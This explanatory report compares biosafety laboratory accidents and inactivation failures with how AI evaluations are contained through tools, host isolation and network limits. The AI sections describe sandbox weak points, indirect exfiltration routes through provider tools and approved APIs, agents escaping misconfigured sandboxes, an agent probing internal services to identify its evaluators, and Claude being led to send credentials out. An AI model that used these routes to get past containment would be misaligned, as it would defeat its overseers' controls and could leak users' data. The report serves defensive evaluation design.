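A better denominator comes from the laboratories of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID). Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on influenza virus transmission between ferrets”*, cite three known infections there in 634,500 person-hours of work in BSL-3 laboratories. That is one infection per 211,500 hours. A full-time year is about 2,000 hours, so the chance of infection was

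2,000 / 211,500 ≈ 0.95%

for each year of full-time BSL-3 work, or roughly 1%. Three infections are not many to base a rate on. If infections occur independently, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.8%.

The infection rate in the select-agent reports is much lower. If about 10,639 people had approved access in each of the seven years, that is roughly 74,500 person-years. Eleven infections is then about 0.015% per person per year, or one sixty-fourth of the NIAID rate. Three of the 11 infections happened in clinical laboratories, whose staff may not have had approved access, so the rate for approved workers may be even lower.

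Much of this gap probably comes from the different denominators. Lipsitch and Inglesby point out that people with access to a laboratory vary greatly in how long they spend there. Someone who enters twice a year adds a full person-year to the select-agent calculation but only a few hours to NIAID's. The two programmes also cover different pathogens and may differ in how many infections they detect. NIAID's figure is the better starting point for estimating the risk of an hour's work, even though it rests on only three cases.

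Using the wrong denominator can make a risk look small. Fox News (2015) reported CDC's observation that the select-agent infection rate was far below the rate of general occupational illness in research facilities. That comparison is of limited use for choosing a biosafety level, which requires knowing the risk to people doing a particular procedure and whether they could infect anyone else.

### Why fewer infections at higher levels prove little

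Many records classify infections by the pathogen's risk group but omit the laboratory's biosafety level. In Blacksell and colleagues' data, 81.2% of infections involved risk group 2 pathogens, 12.6% involved group 3 and 1.0% (three cases) involved group 4. For most of the remaining infections, the pathogen's risk group varied between countries.

Blacksell and colleagues note that the strict requirements for group 3 and 4 pathogens reduce the number of people who work with them, so the lower number of infections does not by itself show that stricter containment is safer. Far more students and hospital technicians handle *Salmonella* than Ebola virus, so more of them would catch it even if the two kinds of laboratory were equally safe.

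Escapes show the opposite pattern. Twelve of the 16 involved risk group 3 pathogens, three involved group 2 and one involved group 4. These counts don't show that laboratories working with group 3 pathogens leak four times as often as those working with group 2. Blacksell and colleagues suggest that the pathogens' transmissibility and activities such as large-scale vaccine production contributed, but that voluntary reporting may also have biased the results. An escape of foot-and-mouth disease virus is likely to prompt an investigation, while a few extra *Salmonella* infections in a city might go unnoticed.

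The Canadian figures for 2024 are even easier to misread as evidence that stricter laboratories are more dangerous. Risk group 3 pathogens made up 36% of those involved in exposures, but only 6.7% of licences were for group 3. There were about 380 such pathogens per 1,000 group 3 licences, nearly eight times the rate of 49 for group 2. But some exposures happened because staff working on an open bench did not know that they were growing a higher-risk pathogen. Many of them probably worked in laboratories with only a group 2 licence, so the group 3 rate includes exposures that happened outside BSL-3 containment.

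Even if the infection rates for each level were accurate, the difference between them would not measure the effect of the barriers alone, because laboratories don't assign pathogens to levels at random. They use BSL-3 for pathogens that are more dangerous when inhaled, which tends to raise the infection rate. They may also give BSL-3 work to their most experienced staff and vaccinate them, which would lower it. Close medical monitoring raises the recorded rate by finding mild infections that another laboratory would miss.

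A fairer test would compare people doing the same work with the same pathogen behind different barriers. Studies of *Brucella* come fairly close. In a review of published cases, staff with high-risk exposures were 9.3 times as likely to become infected as staff with low-risk ones. CDC's high-risk exposures now include handling the bacterium on an open bench and standing within five feet of someone doing so. The comparison is reasonable evidence for keeping *Brucella* in a safety cabinet, but it gives no estimate of how much protection a whole BSL-3 laboratory adds.

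A study of 28 tuberculosis infections among Japanese laboratory workers found that 25 had happened in laboratories without a safety cabinet. How strongly this suggests that cabinets prevent infection depends on what share of all laboratories lacked one.

*Zika Virus Infection During Research Vaccine Development* includes a review of laboratory infections from 2011 to 2020 that recorded each laboratory's biosafety level. The reviewers excluded articles that did not clearly describe the incident. This makes the causes easier to compare, but it removes many of the cases in which nobody knew how the infection happened, which are the most likely to reveal a barrier that failed unnoticed.

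### From infection rates to the risk of a pandemic

The most consequential attempt to use these rates concerned influenza. Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, ran experiments on how H5N1 bird flu could spread through the air between ferrets. In 2014, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby argued in the journal *mBio* that such research could start a pandemic.

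They estimated from CDC data that the chance of a laboratory-acquired infection is at least 0.2% per BSL-3 laboratory per year, and from earlier studies that such an infection would have a 5% to 60% chance of spreading around the world. Multiplying the two gives a pandemic risk of 0.01% to 0.12% (1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 800) for each year that one laboratory does the work.

Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on influenza virus transmission between ferrets*, replied that his laboratory was much safer than average. Only experienced, extensively trained staff could enter, and they handled animals in pairs to reduce mistakes. All experiments took place in sealed cabinets and isolators. Staff wore respirators and had received a vaccine matched to the H5N1 virus. Fouchier calculated that each worker had a one in 10 million chance of infection per year. For ten workers, the combined chance was one in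 a million per year, 2,000 times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's figure for a laboratory.

The two sides disagree mainly about how far one laboratory's extra precautions justify departing from the average. Lipsitch and Inglesby argued that the average already reflects some of those precautions, since many laboratories in the CDC data also vaccinate staff and treat suspected exposures quickly. They added that nobody can be certain a vaccine or drug will work against a new strain before the experiment produces it.

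Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time for escape*, also thought Fouchier's probability was much too low. Fouchier answered in *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time”* (2015) that Klotz had given no scientific justification for how to adjust general rates to a facility's own safety measures. Fouchier called this adjustment "the key challenge in this debate".

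The infection records cannot support a reduction of 2,000 times, although Fouchier was right that an average can overstate the risk of an unusually careful laboratory. At his rate, a thousand identical laboratories would probably have no infections in a century of work, so no existing record is nearly large enough to check it. The estimate depends on judgements about how well each precaution works and whether several could fail together. For example, a tired or rushed worker may mishandle an animal and also put on a respirator badly.

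Lipsitch and Inglesby's figure has firmer support as an average, but it is also rough. At the NIAID rate, ten full-time workers would together have almost a 10% chance of at least one infection a year, nearly 50 times the 0.2% that the CDC data gave for a whole laboratory. Some of the difference might be because a typical laboratory has fewer people or uses its BSL-3 rooms less.

Estimates for a single building can vary even more. The US Department of Homeland Security's first assessment of a planned animal-disease laboratory in Kansas implied a chance of about 70% that foot-and-mouth disease virus would escape and cause an infection within 50 years. The department later lowered its estimate to 0.11%.

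Klotz also made an argument that does not depend on whose infection rate is right. For illustration, he assumed a 10% chance of global spread and 140 million deaths in a pandemic. These values give an expected 14 deaths per laboratory per year at Fouchier's rate of one in a million, and 28,000 at a rate of 0.2%. In a later comment to NIH, Klotz complained that Fouchier had disputed the probability and ignored the deaths. Even a very safe laboratory may be hard to justify if its worst accident could kill millions.

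### Using the records to set a level

These records can help someone choosing a biosafety level see which steps need protection. Needles, spills and cultures on open benches appear repeatedly, in different countries and decades. In the descriptions of Canada's 2024 incidents, Tran and colleagues found that procedure-related exposures often involved staff who had opened or examined a culture on the bench without knowing that it contained a higher-risk pathogen. Two of the pathogens most often involved were *Neisseria meningitidis*, which can cause fatal meningitis, and *Brucella melitensis*.

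Those incidents are the closest match in the data to the problem of an unidentified pathogen, and they support a fairly modest precaution. Where brucellosis is common, reviewers recommend opening every positive blood culture in a safety cabinet, before anyone knows what is in it. This adds protection at the step where the organism has multiplied but has not been identified, and the laboratory doesn't have to move all its work to BSL-3.

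The records are much less useful for estimating the probability of an accident. They don't provide an infection rate for a new pathogen at BSL-2 or BSL-3, because the available rates come from other pathogens and other staff, and are often calculated with an unsuitable denominator. A laboratory can use NIAID's rate of 1% per full-time year as a rough check on its own estimate, and should be suspicious of any figure thousands of times lower. It shouldn't treat a few years without a reported infection as proof that its containment level is high enough.

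Infection counts also don't show whether people followed the rules of the containment level they were supposed to use. In 2007, the organisers of a proficiency test sent an unidentified sample to 1,317 laboratories in the US and Canada, with instructions to open it in a safety cabinet and use BSL-3 practices. It contained a vaccine strain of *Brucella*. Despite the instructions, the sample exposed 916 workers, 679 of them in ways that counted as high-risk. None developed brucellosis, so a record of infections alone would have missed these exposures.

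## Why has containment failed in biological laboratories?

Infection records usually give the immediate cause of an accident, such as a needle or a spill. Official investigations can also explain why the staff thought they were safe. The accidents below fall into three groups: staff misjudged the hazard, a barrier failed, or nobody noticed a release until much later. The investigators did not use these groups, and several accidents fit more than one.

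### Misjudged hazards

Laboratories often kill a pathogen but keep the parts they want to study, a process called inactivation. They can then work on the material at a lower biosafety level, which is safe only if the inactivation worked.

In June 2014, scientists at a CDC laboratory in Atlanta wanted to know whether an instrument that identifies bacteria by their proteins could detect anthrax quickly. They prepared extracts of anthrax and seven other dangerous bacteria at BSL-3, using a chemical treatment from another CDC laboratory, which had shown that it killed *Brucella*. But anthrax, unlike *Brucella*, forms spores, which are dormant cells that can survive harsh chemicals. CDC (2014) found that the scientist who prepared the extracts had assumed the treatment would work on both.

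The scientist tested a little of each extract on a growth plate and saw no growth after 24 hours, although the other laboratory had recommended waiting 48. The extracts then went to BSL-2 laboratories. The plates should have gone into a steriliser, but its door was hard to open, so the scientist put them back in the incubator. A week later, a colleague who had come to dispose of them found anthrax growing on one. CDC acknowledged that if the plates had been sterilised as planned, nobody would have discovered the incident.

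Up to 70 staff were potentially exposed, according to *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016), a report by GAO, the US government's audit office. None became ill. The extracts had spent 24 hours in the chemicals, compared with ten minutes for the sample on the plate, so the extracts probably contained few or no live spores. When CDC later treated 50,000 anthrax spores in the same way for 24 hours, four colonies grew.

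The scientists could have avoided the danger by using a harmless strain, because the instrument identifies only the species. They could also have filtered out the spores, as two published studies recommended. One scientist did filter half of each extract, but only to see whether filtering affected the results.

The same laboratory had sent out live anthrax by mistake in 2006. It then introduced checks written for DNA preparations, but the 2014 extracts contained protein.

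The U.S. Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah made a similar mistake for more than ten years. Its staff grew anthrax spores, used gamma radiation to try to kill them, and supplied them to laboratories developing defences against biological weapons. The Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015) covers 86 batches from 2004 to 2015. Each had tested negative for live spores and received a "death certificate". In May 2015, a private company found live spores in a shipment. Dugway retested the 33 batches it still had, and 17 contained live spores.

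Samples from those batches had gone to 194 laboratories in all 50 US states and nine other countries. US rules exempted inactivated anthrax, so the recipients did not have to register with CDC to work with it. *Army says failures in leadership at biodefense lab led to mishandled anthrax* (Los Angeles Times, 2016) reports that Dugway had sent the vials by FedEx and other commercial carriers. Thirty-one laboratory workers took antibiotics as a precaution, and nobody became ill.

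A Pentagon review put more blame on the test for live anthrax spores than on the irradiation meant to kill them, according to CIDRAP's *Poor inactivation, testing blamed for DoD anthrax errors*. Dugway tested only 5% of each sample, a smaller share than any of the other three military laboratories that handled anthrax. It also tested soon after irradiation, when injured spores may grow too slowly for the test to detect.

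A simple calculation shows how weak a 5% test is. If a batch contains *n* live spores, spread at random, the chance that the test misses all of them is

0.95ⁿ

If a batch contains ten live spores, the test has about a 60% chance of missing them all. The batch would need 59 live spores for that chance to fall below 5%. These figures are optimistic because they assume that every live spore in the tested portion will grow.

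Dugway's staff had some warning that the usual radiation dose might be too low, because tests sometimes found live spores in irradiated batches. They treated each failure as a problem with one batch and irradiated that batch again until it passed. GAO found that the repeated failures did not lead anyone to review the method.

The Army could not attribute the failure to any one cause. It found a "culture of complacency" and evidence that some staff had manipulated or carelessly produced the death certificates. It also said that damaged spores might have repaired themselves after the test. If so, even a much better test on the same day might have missed them.

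In the third case, people misjudged the hazard but kept the right containment. In January 2014, a CDC laboratory contaminated a culture of H9N2, a mild bird flu virus, with the far more dangerous H5N1. CDC's *Report on the Inadvertent Cross-Contamination and Shipment of a Laboratory Specimen* (2014) could not establish exactly how. The scientist reported following the usual procedure, which takes at least 90 minutes. But entry records showed that the scientist left the laboratory only 51 minutes after last visiting the virus freezer, and that time included a shower. The scientist had been rushing to a meeting.

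CDC checked that the culture contained H9N2 but did not test it for other flu viruses. In March it sent a sample to a Department of Agriculture laboratory, where chickens unexpectedly died. That laboratory identified H5N1 and told CDC on 23 May.

Both laboratories had kept the virus at BSL-3 with extra precautions throughout, because US rules require this for all foreign bird flu viruses, mild or severe. The packaging, the transfer permits and the registration of one animal facility fell short of the requirements for H5N1, but CDC knows of nobody who was exposed. Using one level for the whole family of viruses protected staff who were wrong about which strain they had, though it can seem excessive when a strain is mild.

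### Verifying inactivation

US regulators told GAO that they knew of ten incidents of incomplete inactivation of pathogens between 2003 and 2015. GAO searched their database and found another 11. The true number is probably higher, since a laboratory may never learn that inactivation failed if it does not test the material and nobody falls ill. GAO could not calculate a failure rate because nobody knows how often laboratories inactivate pathogens.

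In one of these incidents, a university used a heating block to kill *Burkholderia pseudomallei* without realising that the block had not reached the right temperature. The university had not required a test before the samples left containment, because staff had done the step "thousands of times" and it had always worked. In another, CDC scientists mixed up two sets of Ebola samples and sent the live ones from a BSL-4 laboratory to a lower-level one. Their inactivation method may have been sound, but it could not prevent them from sending the wrong tubes.

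In July 2014, CDC stopped all biological material from leaving its BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories while it improved its procedures. It planned to require the sending laboratory to prove that a pathogen was dead and confirm this in writing, and the receiving laboratory to check as well. In January 2017, the Federal Register (2017) published national rules for the most dangerous regulated pathogens. CDC's *Inactivation Guidance Document* explains how to comply with them.

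A laboratory must first validate its method by showing that it works in its own facility. It can no longer rely on a published procedure or another laboratory's results alone. The guidance recommends testing all of each treated sample at this stage, which avoids the weakness of Dugway's 5% test. The laboratory should validate the method again if it changes the pathogen or the quantity, because a treatment that kills a million organisms, for example, may not kill 100 million.

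After validation, the laboratory may also have to check later batches. For anthrax extracts, it must test at least 10% of the sample or production lot. If the laboratory removes a pathogen only by filtering, it must check every sample. Chemicals left over from the treatment can prevent any surviving organisms from growing on the test plate, which produces a false pass. To rule this out, the laboratory can add live organisms to part of a treated sample and see whether they grow.

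The Federal Select Agent Program, which enforces the rules, also requires a certificate signed by the principal investigator. Dugway had certificates too, so a certificate is only as useful as the test behind it. A more important change is that laboratories must now investigate why an inactivation failed, which the guidance contrasts with simply treating the material again.

Even with all these checks, nobody can prove that a batch contains no live organisms without testing, and so using up, the whole batch. Laboratories therefore add a safety margin. In an example in CDC's guidance, one round of treatment reduces the number of live organisms by a factor of 100,000. Starting from 100 million:

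- One round leaves about 1,000, which a test can count.
- Two rounds leave an expected 0.01, or roughly a 1% chance that one organism survives.
- Three rounds leave about a one in 10 million chance.

No practical test could confirm the last two figures. As the guidance acknowledges, they depend on the assumption that the treatment kills the last few organisms as efficiently as it killed the first millions. If a few cells are unusually resistant, the true risk could be much higher. Extra treatment may destroy the proteins or DNA that researchers want to study, which gives them a reason to keep the margin small.

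### Failed barriers

In August 2007, foot-and-mouth disease broke out among cattle near Pirbright in southern England. The disease rarely affects people, but it spreads quickly among livestock. The Institute for Animal Health (a research centre) and Merial (a vaccine manufacturer) had both recently worked with the same strain at Pirbright. Both worked under Category 4, the UK's strictest containment for animal pathogens.

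Investigators found no defects in the main safety features of either laboratory, such as the air filters. Spratt (2007) concluded in *Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus* that the drains were the most likely source. Both organisations disinfected their liquid waste and sent it through old pipes to a shared treatment plant run by the institute. Inspectors knew that some live virus might survive the first treatment, so they counted the pipes as part of the Category 4 containment. The pipes therefore had to be watertight, but nobody seems to have inspected them thoroughly and regularly.

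The institute did small experiments, for which chemical disinfection was probably enough. Merial grew far more virus, in batches of 6,000 litres, and Spratt was not convinced that its disinfection was fully effective. Merial's site director agreed that live virus probably entered the drain, but the institute's biological safety officer did not appear to know this.

VetClick's *Leaky Drain Led To Foot And Mouth Outbreak* (2007) reports that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the UK's workplace safety regulator, also investigated and judged that contaminated water had probably leaked into the soil. Contractors' vehicles may then have carried the virus towards the first farm. HSE thought the virus had probably entered the drain from Merial, but according to Farmers Weekly's *Foot and mouth disease outbreak reports published* (2007), it also found that Merial had met its duty to treat the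 waste first. Spratt was less certain about the source. The outbreak virus differed from Merial's stock at five genetic positions and from the institute's at six, and that difference is too small to show which site it came from.

Merial could comply with its own obligations and still depend on a leaking pipe. People at Merial, the institute and the environment department, Defra, had worried about the pipes for several years and discussed replacing them, but never found the money. Defra licensed and inspected the site and also funded about 65% of the institute's work there, which put it in an awkward position.

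The disease reached eight farms. That November, a faulty valve at Merial let live virus into the shared drainage again. This time the drainage and treatment system contained it, but The Independent reported that the incident showed communication between the two organisations was still poor. A later government review described "a creeping degradation of standards at Pirbright", according to The Irish Times' *UK FMD blamed on 'shabby' facilities* (2008).

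A larger accident happened in Lanzhou, China, in 2019. In July and August, a factory making *Brucella* vaccine for animals used expired disinfectant to treat its exhaust gas, so live bacteria escaped. The wind carried them to a nearby veterinary research institute, where the first infections were found in November. More than 10,000 people eventually tested positive. As at Pirbright, the main safeguard was a chemical treatment that people trusted without adequately checking whether it still worked.

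### Releases noticed late

Three laboratory infections with the SARS virus occurred after the 2003 epidemic, while doctors were still looking out for the disease. In Singapore, a student studying West Nile virus fell ill in August 2003. An official review concluded that a sample of West Nile virus had been contaminated with SARS virus in a BSL-3 laboratory. The student had no reason to suspect SARS. Doctors took about two weeks to identify it, and nobody else caught it.

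That December, a researcher at a BSL-4 laboratory in Taipei caught SARS while cleaning up leaked waste. He flew to a conference in Singapore before he had symptoms, and tests confirmed SARS only after he returned. Again, nobody else became infected.

The Beijing accident of 2004 was worse, with nine cases in all. GAO describes two researchers who were exposed to SARS virus that their laboratory had not fully inactivated, so the laboratory misjudged the hazard, and the infections were also detected late. A student at the institute fell ill in late March, but the authorities did not announce the outbreak until late April. By then a nurse who had cared for her was also ill, and the student's mother had died.

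Early detection matters most for a disease that spreads between people. The mistake at Dugway went unnoticed for far longer than the one in Beijing, but anthrax does not normally spread that way.

| Accident | Setting | Time to detection | How people found out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CDC anthrax, 2014 | BSL-3 to BSL-2 | 7 days after the first transfer | A plate left in the incubator |
| Dugway anthrax, 2004–2015 | High containment to outside laboratories | Up to 11 years | A recipient's test |
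| CDC H5N1, 2014 | BSL-3 with extra precautions | 18 weeks | Chickens died at another laboratory |
| Pirbright, 2007 | Category 4 | About 1–2 weeks | Sick cattle |
| Lanzhou, 2019 | Vaccine factory | About 3–4 months | Infections at a nearby institute |
| Singapore SARS, 2003 | BSL-3 | About 2 weeks | The student fell ill |
| Taipei SARS, 2003 | BSL-4 | Under 2 weeks | The researcher fell ill |
| Beijing SARS, 2004 | Supposedly inactivated virus | About 4 weeks after the first illness | A nurse fell ill |

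The Pirbright estimate uses HSE's dates for when the virus entered the drain, 22 to 26 July, as reported in *Foot & Mouth outbreak linked to process failings* (Raleigh, 2007).

In each of these cases, people discovered the accident through illness, dead animals, someone else's test or luck, rather than through the laboratory's planned monitoring. There may be other accidents that nobody noticed.

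The response can also be slow after a problem is discovered. The leader of the CDC flu team learned about the H5N1 contamination on 23 May, but CDC's senior leadership didn't hear until 9 July, almost seven weeks later. The team leader had thought there was nothing to report because the virus had never left suitable containment. Another CDC team was still using the contaminated culture a month after the discovery. In the anthrax incident, CDC struggled to work out who had been exposed, partly because staff had followed colleagues through secure doors without swiping their own cards.

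### How much of the risk comes from human error?

The share of incidents caused by human error depends heavily on what counts as an error. Only four of GAO's 21 incidents (19%) involved researchers failing to follow a procedure already shown to work in their laboratory. Six involved flawed or untested procedures, and five involved a missing or unfinished test for live organisms. If all of these count as human error, the share could be as high as 71%, though it is probably lower because some incidents appear in more than one category. An even broader definition could include equipment failures blamed on poor maintenance.

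In 2019, using broader counts, Klotz attributed about two-thirds of potential exposures in one set of US high-containment records to human error, and nearly four-fifths in another. These figures cover reported incidents and don't measure how much of the total risk comes from human error, since a rare equipment failure might expose far more people than a hundred small slips.

Human-reliability analysis is an attempt to estimate the risk directly. Analysts divide a procedure into steps, then estimate how often people get each step wrong and how often another safeguard catches the mistake. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific used this approach in its 2016 analysis for NIH of the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research. It treated human error as a major source of accidents, but had to borrow some error rates from other industries because laboratories had so little data. It concluded that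 too little was known about human error in laboratories to predict reliably how often accidents would cause infections. Its comparisons between types of research were more dependable than its absolute estimates.

Small differences in the borrowed error rates can greatly change the estimate. Suppose a procedure has 50 steps and mistakes are independent. If people get each step wrong once in 1,000 times, the chance of at least one mistake is about 5%. If they get each step wrong once in 100 times, the chance is about 39%. Mistakes are often not independent, though. The CDC flu scientist, for example, may have rushed several steps.

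Better data would narrow these estimates, but current US rules do not require laboratories to report every failed inactivation. According to CDC guidance, human error is "a significant contributor" to these failures. Yet a laboratory does not have to report a failure to regulators if it traces the cause to someone departing from the validated procedure and the material has not left for another location. Many of the mistakes that analysts most need to count may therefore be recorded only in laboratories' own files.

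## What does containment of an AI evaluation consist of?

Containment of an AI evaluation consists of several barriers that testers can set separately. AISI's sandboxing protocol sorts them along three axes. Tooling covers which tools the agent has and whether it can execute code. Host covers the barrier between the sandbox and the machine it runs on. Network covers what the sandbox can reach beyond that machine, including the internet. AISI announced the protocol in August 2025, along with software for building sandboxes, and intended it to help managers and technical leads decide on precautions case by case. At the time, AISI was mainly concerned that agents might accidentally damage infrastructure, although it was already running more evaluations that deliberately tested whether an agent could escape. In its later Engineering Playbook, AISI describes the aim as "matching containment to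 the risk of the work".

Separate axes are useful because different evaluations can run behind different barriers. For example, testing whether an agent can repair a program requires code execution but perhaps no internet, while testing how an agent copes with malicious web pages requires some kind of web access but perhaps no command line. It would be hard to say which test needs the higher level on a single scale from low to high.

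### Tools

An agent that cannot execute code has very few ways to attack its surroundings. Testers can also give an agent a narrower version of a tool. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives the example of an agent that can only read a database, which a company can use far more widely than one that can change live data.

The agent's commands run in the sandbox, but a tool's own code often runs outside it. *Sandboxing*, part of AISI's documentation for its open-source evaluation software, Inspect, gives the example of web search. That tool doesn't use the sandbox, so it keeps working after testers switch off the sandbox's network. The same is true of any tool testers write themselves that fetches something from the internet directly. To know what an agent can reach, testers have to check where each tool runs.

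Tools hosted by another company are harder to check than locally installed ones. Testers can read a local tool's code and keep it at one version, but Anthropic points out that a remote tool can change at any time after someone has approved it.

Taking tools away makes the evaluation less realistic. AISI acknowledges that it is hard to predict which tools a model will need for a long task, so removing one may cause a failure that has little to do with the model's ability. Cyber evaluations can't rely much on restricting tools, because an agent that can't execute code can't show much of its hacking ability. Their containment has to come mostly from the host and network barriers.

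### The boundary between the sandbox and the machine

Programs open files, send data and start other programs by making requests, called system calls, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Code that takes over a kernel controls everything running on it, according to *Isolation Levels*, part of the documentation of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents. The main kinds of host boundary differ in which kernel receives the agent's system calls.

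The weakest boundary is an ordinary container. It gives a program its own files and a restricted view of the machine, but containers share the machine's kernel, according to Docker's *Isolation layers*. If that kernel has a serious flaw, an agent in a container may be able to reach the rest of the machine, including any other evaluations running on it.

A user-space kernel adds a layer between the sandboxed program and the real kernel. The best-known one, gVisor, is a program that imitates the Linux kernel. According to gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents*, it intercepts all of the sandboxed program's system calls. It handles most of them itself, so the sandboxed program has little direct contact with the real kernel, and an attack written for the real kernel reaches gVisor instead.

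A virtual machine has its own complete kernel, and a layer beneath it called a hypervisor shares out the physical hardware. An agent that took over the virtual machine's kernel would still have to break through the hypervisor to escape. Google Cloud's *Isolate workloads by using GKE Sandbox* rates this isolation as stronger than gVisor's. AISI's toolkit supports both containers and virtual machines, with the virtual machines intended for high-risk evaluations.

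Stronger boundaries make some software fail. On one type of virtual machine that METR uses, 32-bit programs don't run by default, browsers can't start with their built-in protection on, and a program can't use more memory than the task requested, even briefly. If a cyber task depends on an old 32-bit program, the agent may fail because the program never started. METR therefore advises testers to launch one small run before a large batch.

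Testers can also misjudge a boundary by inspecting it from inside the sandbox. Some settings that look dangerously open under gVisor are part of its imitation of the Linux kernel and have no effect on the real machine. METR tells people scoring escape tests to judge whether the agent reached the real machine and to ignore how exposed the sandbox looked.

AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* found that advanced models told to escape in SandboxEscapeBench tests could often get out of sandboxes that had common configuration mistakes.

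### The network

Network barriers protect other people's systems, the testers' own internal network and any confidential data in the sandbox. Testers can block all outside connections, allow only named sites or allow access to the whole internet.

METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* explains that, by default, a sandbox on its platform can reach only the other containers in the same run and an internal DNS service. Testers must request internet access, and even then the platform blocks METR's internal network and the cloud provider's metadata service, which gives machines information about themselves.

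Inspect blocks network access in Docker sandboxes by default, but testers can remove the block by accident. The block is part of a configuration that Inspect generates only when testers don't write their own. Docker's own default allows outbound internet access, so a tester who writes a configuration just to give the sandbox more memory could also connect it to the internet. AISI's documentation warns about this and gives the line that restores the block.

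A list of approved sites is a compromise between full internet access and none. On many METR installations, a strict sandbox reaches those sites through a proxy, a server that checks each request. The proxy normally lets the agent read from a site but not upload to it, so the agent can copy a public code repository but can't send changes back. This makes leaks harder, but METR cautions that an agent can still send information out by putting it in the address of a request.

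Blocking the network can make an evaluation impossible as well as unrealistic. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* notes that many of its evaluations need services it doesn't control, for instance to let an agent read documentation or use third-party tools. Partial access can distort results. In one of METR's set-ups, the proxy accepts each connection before it knows whether anything is at the other end. If an agent scans a machine for open ports, the numbered entry points for network traffic, every port will look open. The agent may then waste hours on ports that aren't actually open, which will lower its score.

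AISI also warns that removing all identifying details from a sandbox may not stop an agent from recognising a test, since their absence can be a clue too.

### Indirect outbound access

An agent in a sandbox with no direct internet connection may still be able to reach the internet, for example through tools run by the model's provider. Several AI companies offer web search or code execution on their own servers. If the agent asks for a search, the company's server makes the connection and returns the result with the model's reply. The sandbox's network rules have no effect because none of that traffic leaves from the sandbox. METR tells testers to treat switching on such a tool as granting network access, and to leave these tools off in high-risk evaluations unless the evaluation is about them. METR's list of approved sites doesn't restrict these tools, since the provider's servers can reach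 the whole internet.

An approved site can also be an indirect route. Anthropic discovered this with Claude Cowork, a product that lets its model work on files on a user's computer. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine with a list of approved addresses. For the product to work, the list had to include Anthropic's API, the service through which software uses its models, and the company trusted the API because it was its own. But the API also accepted file uploads to any customer's account, and an outside party reported that a malicious document could make Claude send a user's files to a stranger's account. The virtual machine and the list had both worked as designed. Anthropic now blocks requests to the API unless they carry the session's credentials. It says an approved address is better understood as a grant of capability, which would mean that testers who approve a site are approving everything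 it lets a visitor do.

Internal services can reveal a lot to an agent even if they pass nothing on to the internet. AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox that at first connected only to internal proxies for language models, and asked it to find out how and why it had been deployed. The agent identified AISI by name, worked out the full name of the staff member running it and described part of the institute's cloud systems. One request to an internal service returned the names of more than a thousand specially trained models, which the agent used to reconstruct a timeline of AISI's research. AISI tried to harden the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly found new ways to recover the same information. Because AISI had told the agent to investigate, the experiment shows what the agent can do but is weak evidence of how often an agent would do this unprompted. Such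 information could still make a later attack easier, or leak through any outside service the agent is allowed to use.

"No internet access" in an evaluation's description could therefore mean only that the sandbox can't open a connection itself, or it could mean that the testers have also checked every tool, proxy and approved service the sandbox can reach. Only the second is good evidence that there is no outbound access.

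### METR's standard and strict levels

METR's evaluation platform, Hawk, is built on Inspect and offers two containment levels, standard and strict. Testers get standard unless they ask for strict or the operator of their installation has made strict the default.

| | Standard | Strict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Host boundary | Usually an ordinary container | A user-space kernel or a virtual machine |
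| Internet access if nobody asks for it | None | None |
| Who can grant internet access | The task's own settings | The testers' settings for the whole evaluation |
| Privileges | Programs may gain privileges they didn't start with | Programs may not, and the administrator account loses most of its powers |

The change in who controls the network may be the most useful one for organisations that share tasks. At the standard level, a task written by somebody else can come with internet access that the testers didn't ask for. At the strict level, such a task won't start if the testers have allowed none. If they have approved some sites, their list replaces the task's own.

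Strict also rejects tasks that turn off its network rules, replace the DNS service, or add new test cases while they run. If testers explicitly choose strict, it rejects runs that have no sandbox. It can't be used when a person does the task for comparison with the agent, because the person would have no way to log in. METR says strict never silently drops a control. In most cases the evaluation stops at the start with an error that identifies the setting at fault, which is much safer than a warning that may go unread.

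Too much containment is harder to notice. Hawk gives no error when the testers' list leaves out a site the task needs, so the mistake shows up only as failed connections during the run.

Several exceptions weaken strict:

- **Graphics processors (GPUs).** METR's stronger host boundaries don't support these chips, which a task may need to train a model. Testers can allow them, but the part of the sandbox that uses the GPU then runs in an ordinary container on the machine's own kernel. METR suggests compensating with no internet, closer monitoring, human approvals or a dedicated machine. Other platforms can run GPUs under gVisor, although Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* notes that gVisor doesn't protect against every flaw in the chips' driver software.
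- **Provider-run tools.** Strict blocks these only on installations where the operator has turned that restriction on, and testers can lift it for an evaluation.
- **Mixed evaluations.** Testers can mark single tasks as strict in an evaluation that is otherwise standard. All the tasks share one access token for the model, so the block on provider-run tools doesn't apply to any of them.
- **User credentials.** The block also doesn't apply if the evaluation reaches the model with a user's own credentials instead of restricted ones.
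- **Open internet.** Testers can allow every site and still be at strict.

METR could call two evaluations strict even if one runs in a virtual machine with no outbound access and the other has full internet access and a GPU on a shared kernel. Anyone relying on a report that an evaluation was "strict" therefore also needs the list of exceptions. METR doesn't yet automatically test a sandbox for ways out before a cyber evaluation, and asks testers to read the final network settings themselves.

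### Credentials and shared services

The three axes describe where an agent can go, but passwords and access keys determine what it can do there. METR keeps the key for the model outside the sandbox, where the program that runs the evaluation calls the model, and Hawk rejects any configuration that contains a key. If a task needs to log in to an outside service, the proxy can add the credential after the request leaves the sandbox. The agent never receives the credential, so it can't steal it, but it can still use it because the proxy will attach it to any request that fits the testers' rules.

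An Anthropic exercise from February 2026 shows why testers shouldn't rely on the model to protect credentials. A researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude innocent-looking instructions that included sending the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. The instructions came from the legitimate user, so the model's safeguards had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only barriers in the environment would have worked, such as keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach or blocking the outgoing request.

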